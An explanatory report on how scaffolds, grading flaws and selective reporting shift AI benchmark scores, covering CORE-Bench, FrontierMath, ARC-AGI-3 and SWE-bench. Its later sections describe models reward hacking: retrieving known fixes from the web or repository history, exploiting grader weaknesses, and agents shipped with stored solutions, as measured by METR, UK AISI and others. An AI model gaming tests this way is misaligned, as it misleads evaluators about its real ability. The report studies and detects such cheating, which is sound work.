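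Of the 53-point rise from 42% to 95%, 36 points came from moving to Claude Code and 17 from corrected marking. Only the Claude Code run has corrected marks, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Claude Code also cost less. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Code* lists $87 for Opus 4.5, and its page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists $169 for CORE-Agent, though neither figure allows for discounts on repeated text.

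Claude Code did not help every Claude model. These are the scores under the original grading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.1. The benchmark's creators were unsure why, but suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

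Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt the benchmark in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that an agent could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file that already contained it. They repaired or removed these tasks, added ten new ones, and ran several scaffolds on the resulting 39.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode (open source) | Developer's own product |
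|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

On the new set of tasks, the gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code for Opus 4.5 is under 8 points, or three tasks, which could easily be chance. Claude Code also used the model's extended reasoning, while CORE-Agent did not. Much of the original 36-point gap may have come from flawed tasks, although the new set differs too much from the old one to be certain. With Opus 4.6, the outsiders' scaffold, CORE-Agent, scored higher than Claude Code, which is evidence that a developer's product doesn't always work best with its own models.

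GPT-5.4 was a poor fit for CORE-Agent, where it solved 20 tasks, compared with 37 in OpenAI's Codex CLI at the same reasoning setting. Part of the reason is visible in the logs. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 took its answer from a picture of a chart in 56% of runs, often after it had given up on running the paper's code. It did this in 1% of runs in Codex CLI. Agents that fixed the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote it from scratch. GPT-5.4 solved every task in at least one scaffold.

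On CORE-Bench, an insider showed that outsiders had underestimated the model, the reverse of what happened with Naptime. The outsiders' 42% came from a scaffold chosen to rank models fairly, so it would have been weak evidence that Opus 4.5 could not do the work. The MathArena team, which admits to having underestimated models itself, first tries to reproduce a developer's score and publishes its own only once it can explain any difference. This guards against careless setups but cannot reveal an ability that the developer also missed.

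### FrontierMath's open problems (2026)

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of hard problems with known answers. Epoch keeps a separate collection of unsolved research problems. AI Beat (2026) reports that a problem qualifies for that collection only if a solution would be publishable in its own right.

GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved none of them when it was first tested. The only source for this is a commentary site, Garry's List, which adds that the model made some new observations on one problem and that the problem's author found them "relatively uninteresting".

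Later in March 2026, two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open problem about hypergraphs, which are collections of points together with groups of those points. The problem asks for hypergraphs that avoid a certain pattern and are larger than those the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had constructed. Barreto and Price used a prompting method they had developed on Paul Erdős's problems, according to AI Beat. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits a third user, Geby Jaff, with solving it shortly afterwards. Brian planned to write up the result for publication, and *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* gives a computer-checked version of the construction.

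Epoch then finished a general scaffold for the collection and gave other models four attempts each. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved the problem once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and the ordinary version of GPT-5.4 each solved it twice. Epoch did not check whether these models could also write a full general proof.

So neither the users' prompts nor the most expensive model was essential. At least three other released models could solve the problem some of the time in a standard setup, and Opus 4.6 had been available since February. If the first test gave GPT-5.4 Pro only a few tries, bad luck could explain its failure just as well as poor prompting could. The users may have contributed mainly by showing that the problem was worth more attempts.

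Solutions that users announce are hard to turn into scores. Epoch AI notes that users often leave out how many attempts they made and how much they spent, and that a skilled mathematician may have steered the model. Some answers were already in the literature. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro was credited with solving several Erdős problems, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that problem 397 had appeared in a Chinese olympiad selection test in 2012. The hypergraph result is less open to these doubts, because Epoch published the full chat and other models repeated the solution in a setup Epoch controlled.

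Barreto was an outside user when he and Price solved the problem, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that he expected to join OpenAI's science team soon.

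## What do the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks show about gains after release?

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that maintains the ARC-AGI puzzles, tests most leading models on tasks it keeps hidden. It has also tested some of the scaffolds that outsiders built around those models, so scores with and without a scaffold often come from the same tester and tasks. This was rare in hacking and mathematics. As in the Naptime case, the low scores come from the benchmark's owner, not the models' developers.

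### The puzzles and the hidden tasks

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) keeps the format but combines several rules or steps, so a typical task takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has at most seven kinds of action, and must discover the controls, rules and goal.

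An AI's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how few moves it uses as well as which levels it clears. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the score for a level is the number of moves a strong human player needed, divided by the number the AI needed, and then squared. If the human took 10 moves, an AI that took 20 gets 25% and one that took 100 gets 1%. Levels the AI never clears score zero, and later levels count for more. Because of the squaring, a scaffold that halves the number of moves can quadruple the score on a level, so ratios between ARC-AGI-3 scores exaggerate differences in skill.

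Each benchmark has public, semi-private and fully private tasks. Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private tasks, but it sends them to AI companies' servers when it tests their models, so there is a small risk that they leak. It reserves the fully private tasks for a competition whose entries run without internet access. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private.

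ARC Prize deliberately made the public games easier than the hidden ones, for both people and AI, and gave the hidden games mostly different mechanics. Its official leaderboard never uses public scores. ARC Prize released a scaffold that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying a human's moves, to show how little a perfect public score can mean.

### Three scaffolds for the grid puzzles

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. He ran the programs on the puzzle's example grids and kept those that reproduced every example. Generating thousands of programs was useful because he could check each one against the examples.

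According to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, his system scored 43% on semi-private tasks, compared with 5% for plain GPT-4o. It scored about the same on public tasks, at 42%, so he had not merely tuned it to puzzles he could see. By contrast, the program that won the 2020 competition scored 39% on public tasks and 17% on semi-private ones.

In late 2025, the startup Poetiq built a system on Google's Gemini 3 Pro that had the model propose a solution, check it and revise it repeatedly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the system scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, at $30 per task. ARC Prize had scored Gemini 3 Pro alone at about 31%, for roughly $0.81 per task.

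In February 2026, Johan Land's system, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 72.9% on the same benchmark at about $39 per task. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest version of the model on its own, had scored about 54% at roughly $16 per task. Land's system combined many methods, so comparing it with a single model is rougher than the other two comparisons.

| System | Benchmark | Plain model | With scaffold | Share of failures removed |
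|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | 43% | 40% |
| Poetiq, Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% | 33% |
| Land, GPT-5.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | 72.9% | 41% |

Each scaffold removed between a third and two fifths of the failures, though the three gains differ widely as ratios. Poetiq's system cost about 37 times as much per task as the plain model, and Land's cost about two and a half times as much.

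Newer models soon did better without these scaffolds. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July, five months after Land's result. Some of the improvement may come from training on similar puzzles. ARC Prize noticed that a Gemini 3 model used the benchmark's standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. ARC Prize believes developers have trained their models heavily on the puzzle format, intentionally or not.

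### Claude Opus 5, from 30% to 100%

At ARC-AGI-3's release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%, and on July 24 ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%. The testers had little time and ran Opus 5 only at its "High" reasoning setting.

Two teams then reported perfect or nearly perfect scores with the same model. Amazon Web Services announced 99.95% with its open-source toolkit, Strands Agents, in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. NVIDIA announced 100% with a system called AVO.

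Both scores come from the easier games. Nvidia states that it used only the 25 public games. Strands reports 25 games, the size of the public set, but compares its result with the 30.16% that Opus 5 got on semi-private games. Nvidia used the benchmark's official scorecard, so there is little reason to doubt its count of levels and moves. Neither team reports that ARC Prize ran its system on hidden games, and ARC Prize does not by default verify scores submitted to its community leaderboard.

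Easier games cannot explain the whole difference, though. The Decoder article *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that when ARC Prize published Opus 5's results, all the models it had tested without scaffolds had together completed only six of the 25 public games. Opus 5 completed all 25 with each of the two scaffolds, so each scaffold added at least 19 games. The size of the gain on hidden games is unknown.

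Strands' scaffold writes every board to a text file and keeps a log of the whole game. The model searches the log with ordinary command-line tools, writes and runs scripts to test its ideas, and saves a list of moves. A separate program plays the moves, records what happened and calls the model again. The model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games.

Strands presents this as the same minimal software its customers use, but the published code builds on PRO-LONG, a scaffold other researchers designed around ARC-AGI-3, and borrows its tools. The general toolkit may not have been enough by itself, since Strands did not report a run without the borrowed parts.

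AVO began as a coding agent for speeding up programs that run on Nvidia's chips. It saves notes and test results across conversations with the model, and a supervisor steps in when the agent stalls or repeats itself. Nvidia connected it to the games through an interface based partly on VISTA, another ARC-AGI-3 scaffold. VISTA had already cleared the same 183 levels with Opus 5 in 7,542 moves, while AVO needed 6,624.

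Nvidia misleadingly says in its post's subtitle that AVO "elevates Claude Opus 5 from a 30% model baseline to 100%". The reasoning setting and test conditions also differed between the two scores, so the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution, as Nvidia warns later in the post.

### What the standard scaffold threw away

Five days after the Opus 5 result, OpenAI argued that ARC Prize's scaffold had hidden much of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. The model reasons privately before it replies, but the scaffold sent back only its visible replies on the next turn, so it had to work out the game again at every move. The scaffold also deleted the oldest turns once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model eventually could no longer see its early moves.

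OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and the other summarises old turns instead of deleting them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the Opus score comes from the harder semi-private games. With ARC Prize's scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

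In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had earlier studied 160 runs by two weaker models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and described what looked like failures of reasoning. A model would notice that a key rotated an object but never work out what the rotation was for. It would mistake a new game for Tetris or Breakout, or clear a level by luck and carry a wrong theory into the next one. OpenAI saw similar confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and traced much of it to lost memory. Lost memory may not explain the older models' mistakes, but OpenAI's finding shows how hard it is to tell a missing ability from a bad setup by reading transcripts.

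Lost memory is especially harmful in these games because a player can't look up a rule it has worked out for itself. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, tested this with an artificial task in which a model needed a fact it had seen much earlier. After the scaffold deleted the fact, the model answered correctly in all 200 trials when it could look the fact up again, but in 15 when it could not, about as many as guessing would produce.

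He then tested the parts of ARC Prize's scaffolds separately, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. ARC Prize calls its original scaffold Standard. A newer one, the Provider Adapter, keeps each company's private reasoning and summarises old turns.

| Setup | Mean score on four games |
|---|---|
| Standard, which deletes old turns and invites the model to take notes | 9.2 |
| Summaries of old turns, with the invitation to take notes | 63.1 |
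| Summaries of old turns, without the invitation | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter: summaries and retained reasoning, without the invitation | 71.8 |

Summarising old turns and inviting the model to take notes closed most of the gap without any feature specific to Google's models. The averages are unreliable, though, because each uses only one run per game, and two runs of the Standard setup on the same game scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also chose games on which the gap was already large, so the average gain over all 25 would probably be smaller.

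### GPT-6 Astra under both scaffolds

ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is much stronger evidence. ARC Prize ran the model on the semi-private games with both scaffolds, at six reasoning settings. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each run.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
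| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different settings, but the gain is at least 36 points at every setting. Higher spending cannot explain the gain, because the better scaffold was cheaper every time. Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter with the reasoning setting at "none" than in the Standard scaffold at full effort.

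Some reports then credited the new model with gains that came from the scaffold. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that many outlets, including her own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Under the Standard scaffold, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a complaint that rival developers cannot use the Provider Adapter. That seems wrong, since ARC Prize publishes the code and Lencevicius ran it with a Google model.

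OpenAI designed the memory features that raised Astra's score and advertised the higher score itself, so these results do not show an outsider getting more out of the model than its developer had. The low score came from a neutral scaffold meant for ranking models, as with the first CORE-Bench result for Opus 4.5.

Leading models have since scored at or near 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. It gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the scaffold, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the older Standard scores. Smaller models remain far behind, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%, and an outside scaffold could still raise their scores a lot.

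### Whose ability does a scaffold show?

ARC Prize argues that when a model uses a scaffold built for the benchmark's games, its score partly reflects the intelligence of the person who built the scaffold. People can take the benchmark without special preparation or tools, so ARC Prize wants models to do the same. Its original policy kept such scaffolds off the official leaderboard.

Its main evidence is an experiment from before the release. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general scaffolds while seeing only three of the public games, then ran the scaffolds on the full public set. The Duke scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a game called TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the scaffold.

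ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.6 could read the board and send valid moves, since the right strategy brought it close to a perfect score on TR87. It also concluded that success with a purpose-built scaffold on familiar games did not carry over to new ones. The example supports the first conclusion better than the second. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games that the builders worked from, so the scaffold carried over to one unfamiliar game and failed on another. An average over all the games, or a report of TR87 alone, would have hidden this difference.

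OpenAI replied that no test measures a model alone, and that testers should use the settings customers use. François Chollet, the benchmark's creator, partly agreed. He accepted general settings that a company offers to every user, but still ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He thought it acceptable for settings to differ between companies if testers reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both of its own scaffolds.

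Chollet's distinction is sensible, but some scaffolds are hard to classify. AVO's memory and supervisor came from another field, while its interface to the games drew partly on VISTA. When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the model wrote its own maze solver for one game and later its own programs for combat and moving guards, but PRO-LONG's makers had provided the environment to run them. ARC Prize attributes that result to the model and its tools together, partly because its human players had no computer to help them.

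In other cases the added ability clearly comes from outside the model. According to the software company Agno's own figures, Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 37.33 to 96.42 after it received notes that GPT-5.6 had written while playing. The smaller model could follow good notes, but it had not worked out the games itself.

A developer can also prepare a model for a benchmark by training it on similar games, and rules about scaffolds would not prevent this. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 and its format had become public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thought this pattern fitted training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, though his test could not show what data Anthropic had used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that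 the results did not rule out a broad improvement in reasoning.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested models that wrote their own scaffolds instead of relying on a human builder. Each model used a fixed set of basic coding tools to build a complete scaffold, played five games with it and revised the code twice. Across 27 such attempts, scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect, so some models could build an effective scaffold themselves, while others needed people to supply one. But scores improved more on the five practice games than on games held back for the final test, and some revisions that cut costs also lowered the score.

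## Which reported gains fail when they are checked?

A scaffold that improves more on its practice games than on new ones has partly adapted to the practice games, so the practice score overstates what it can do. An outside score can also be too high because the team published the luckiest of many runs, or because the model found the answers or passed the grading program without doing the task. Researchers have found all of these errors, sometimes in widely reported results. They have also found tests that reject correct work, which makes models look weaker than they are.

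### Tuning, and picking the best of many

Teams usually tune a scaffold by reading its failed runs, and Palisade did this with the same hacking puzzles it reported results on. *AI Agents That Matter*, by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, found that many agent benchmarks have an inadequate held-out set for separate testing, or none at all.

Reporting only the best-scoring of several scaffolds inflates the score even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose a team builds ten equally good scaffolds, each with a 50% chance of solving any task in a 100-task benchmark. The team runs each scaffold once and publishes the best result.

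If a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 test items, the standard deviation of its score on a single run (the typical distance from its average) is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5 points. A run has about an 18% chance of scoring 55% or more by luck. Over ten runs, the chance that all fall short is 0.82¹⁰, or about 13%, so there is about an 87% chance that at least one reaches 55%.

| Score | Chance that one run reaches it | Chance that the best of ten reaches it |
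|---|---|---|
| 55% | 18% | 87% |
| 58% | 7% | 50% |
| 60% | 3% | 25% |

If a team runs ten scaffolds once each, and all have a true success rate of 50% with a standard deviation of about 5 points, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true rate, or nearly 8 points. The team could report a rise from 50% to 58% in good faith, but if it ran the winning scaffold again, it would get 50% on average.

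Trying a hundred scaffolds and reporting the best score raises the expected bonus to between 12 and 13 points. With 500 tasks instead of 100, the expected bonus for the best of ten scaffolds falls to about 3.4 points. The bonus is also smaller when tasks differ in difficulty. If every scaffold always solves 40 of the 100 tasks, never solves another 40 and has an even chance on each of the remaining 20, only those 20 results vary. The best of ten then gains about 3.4 points.

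When announcing a model, a developer may also search through many configurations for its own model while copying older or weaker results for its rivals, as Marie (2026) notes in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. The resulting tables can make it look as if an outsider has beaten a developer. On a benchmark called AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5, but Meta reported 50.3% for the same model when it announced its own Muse Spark 1.3. GPT-5.6 Sol also rose, from 19.6% in Anthropic's table to 46.7% in Meta's. Better elicitation is unlikely to explain such large gains in both rival models at once, so the benchmark version, budget or scoring probably differed.

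### Two claims that collapsed

In June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues published *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*. They had collected 4,550 questions from the courses MIT requires for degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. GPT-3.5 solved a third of them. They reported that GPT-4, with prompt engineering, got a perfect score on a test set that excluded questions with images.

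Three MIT students, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, checked the claim of a perfect score by reading the test questions and the code. They found that about 4% of the questions lacked information needed to answer them, which made the perfect score suspect. Some prompts also contained worked examples almost identical to the question, with the answer included.

A more basic flaw was that GPT-4 graded its own answers against the official solutions, and the system tried another prompt whenever it marked an answer wrong. The model therefore got several attempts, and the system used the official solutions to decide when to stop, which a student sitting the exam could not do. The researchers soon withdrew the paper, but they said it was because they lacked permission to release the data.

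In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the writing-software company HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B as a fine-tuned version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B. He called it the best open model in the world and reported a score of 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested the released weights and found that they did worse than Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer's team said something had gone wrong with the upload and gave the company access to a private service. That version did better, though not as well as claimed, and Artificial Analysis could not verify which model it was testing. In October, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, investigated and reported a bug in the scoring code that had inflated the mathematics scores. The corrected GSM8K score was about 95%, roughly what Meta had reported for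 Llama 3.1 70B.

### Answers within the model's reach

Many benchmarks take their tasks from public sources, so models may see the answers in training. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes using GPT-5 to question three models from different developers about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce the original human fix or precise details of the task description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that wasn't in the task description, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

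An outside team's gain is more likely to be false when the model can find answers in the test environment than when it has memorised them. Memorised answers raise both the developer's score and the outside team's, because both teams use the same weights. But the scaffold determines whether the model can reach answers in the test environment, so a team that allows web access may beat one that blocks it without improving the model's coding.

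Naman Jain, at the code-editor company Cursor, measured reward hacking on SWE-Bench Pro, which asks models to change real software projects. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, he had an AI auditor read the record of each of Claude Opus 4.8's 731 attempts. It concluded that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix from the web or the project's history. Jain then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the test again.

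| Model | Usual scaffold | Restricted scaffold | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by less than one point. If the auditor was right, about 55 points of Opus 4.8's original score came from retrieved fixes, yet blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14. The model could evidently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answers. Part of the drop may also reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, which gives it a reason to criticise public ones, but its own model did worst.

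How often models retrieve published answers varies between evaluations. NIST, the US standards institute, found only three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge in the Cybench hacking set by using an answer published online, one such case for o3, and none for the other models it examined. NIST also reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI, an outside evaluator, blocked a site that hosted many benchmarks.

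Sometimes the scaffold contains the answers. The organisers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, described several cases on their public leaderboard in *Leaderboard integrity update*. The startup OpenBlock changed the time limits for its agent OB-1, and later stored encrypted solutions inside the agent. The organisers removed OB-1, and the company apologised. QuantFlow's agent Pilot included the benchmark's test files, which the company called an accident. A third agent, ForgeCode, sometimes downloaded a solution and put it in its own instructions, so the organisers scored those attempts as zero. Some of this was deliberate and some perhaps careless, but all of it made the outside scores poor measures of the underlying model.

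### Passing without doing the task

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the grading instead of doing the task. Earlier tests also had such weaknesses. In Meta's CyberSecEval 2, models could cause a crash without finding the memory bug, and ARC Prize got a perfect score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying recorded moves.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated auditor called BenchJack and ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, desktop software and command-line work. It found ways to score nearly 100% on nine of them without solving a single task. The 219 flaws it found included answers left where the agent could read them and marking programs that relied on results the agent could alter. On four better-designed benchmarks, rounds of attack and repair cut the share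 of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10%.

*Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found implementation flaws in more than half of the agent benchmarks it reviewed. In one benchmark, an agent could pass some tasks by doing nothing.

These audits prove that false scores are possible, but not that any particular published score is false. To learn how often models cheat, researchers have to examine real runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested on its ReAct scaffold. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, as cheating. Its estimate of Sol's time horizon, at a 50% success rate, depended almost entirely on what it did with those attempts:

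| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Each of the three rules can skew the estimate. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for a high estimate. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, it judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models.

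UK AISI found that every model it tested for cheating on hacking tasks cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Over 475 runs per model, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 12.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 11.4% for GPT-5.5. Sol stood out in METR's tests but not in AISI's. Prompts may explain some of the difference, since METR believes they affect cheating rates and Jain saw more attempts to cheat when he told models to keep working without stopping.

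In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a reward-hacking test, and announced that Anthropic and OpenAI models had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5% (Gray Swan, 2026). iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These scenarios were meant to test for reward hacking, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary benchmarks, but they suggest that a surprising outside score for Gemini 3.8 Flash needs closer checking than one for GPT-6.2 Astra.

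### Tests that reject correct answers

Faulty tests can also hide ability. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Some tests insisted on details the task had never specified, such as the name of a particular function. Others checked for features that the task description left out. (Wang and colleagues describe this audit as finding tests that wrong answers could pass, but OpenAI's main finding was that tests rejected right ones.)

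Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that neither guessed the hidden requirements nor remembered the answers would struggle to score above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. This ceiling makes outside gains near the top look smaller than they are. For example, a rise from 70% to 80% removes a third of all failures, but about 70% of the failures a model could fairly be expected to fix.

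OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers reviewing separately judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The LessWrong post *SWE Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

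If every broken task had rejected correct answers, a model working honestly could hardly have scored above 70%, yet the best model reached 80.3%. Some models must have passed broken tasks by guessing, remembering or looking up the fix, or because the tests were too lenient. The engineers found that 9.4% of all tasks had tests weak enough to accept incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from project histories. A published score can therefore include errors in both directions, and nobody can tell the net error without checking the tasks one by one.

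### Checks that separate real gains from false ones

Held-out tasks expose gains from tuning and lucky selection, provided the team fixes its scaffold before running them. In the ten-scaffold example, the winner's score would fall back to about 50% on a fresh set. Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline passed such a check when MathArena ran it on a contest held after the code's release. Held-out tasks do not reveal reward hacking if they share the weakness that the model exploits, so the benchmark also needs repair. Experts audited every task in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) for this reason.

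Outside verification would have exposed Reflection 70B at once if the team had allowed it before the announcement. A verifier needs the actual weights or a service whose model it can identify, along with the code and settings. It may also depend on the company it is checking. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

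Transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, show how it got its score. On RE-Bench, METR first inspected the runs with unusually high scores (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). Where it found cheating, it read every run on that task and found many more attempts to cheat, many of which had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. On tasks that are only passed or failed, no score stands out, so METR had another model search the transcripts, which raised many false alarms. Terminal-Bench now requires transcripts for every successful attempt and uses an AI judge to look for cheating, and teams can challenge its findings. If a team cannot release transcripts, NIST suggests that the team publish the configuration and explain how it reviewed them.

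A sudden rise on only one benchmark is a reason to read the transcripts. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how a model that the AI company Poolside was training rose 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%, without improving on other benchmarks. Poolside's engineers soon traced the rise to an exploit.

Budgets also have to match. The simplest way is to give the original setup the same budget as the new one, as Project Zero did for the number of attempts when it reran Meta's prompt. For many published gains, nobody has done this, so it's unknown how much of each gain comes from the scaffold alone.

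## How much does changing the scaffold move the score of the same model?

The gains in the earlier sections are well known partly because they are large, and teams have little reason to announce a new scaffold that didn't change the score. But some researchers have run the same models on the same tasks in several scaffolds and reported all the results. Their estimates of the scaffold's effect range from no detectable difference to 48 points.

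### Large effects

The largest differences are on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), where the CORE-Bench team publishes its scores. HAL typically tests a model in two scaffolds, one designed for the benchmark and a general-purpose one in which the model acts only by writing Python code. Zhang and colleagues note that on HAL's 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the general scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, since the standard deviation of a single run on 50 tasks is at most about 7 points.

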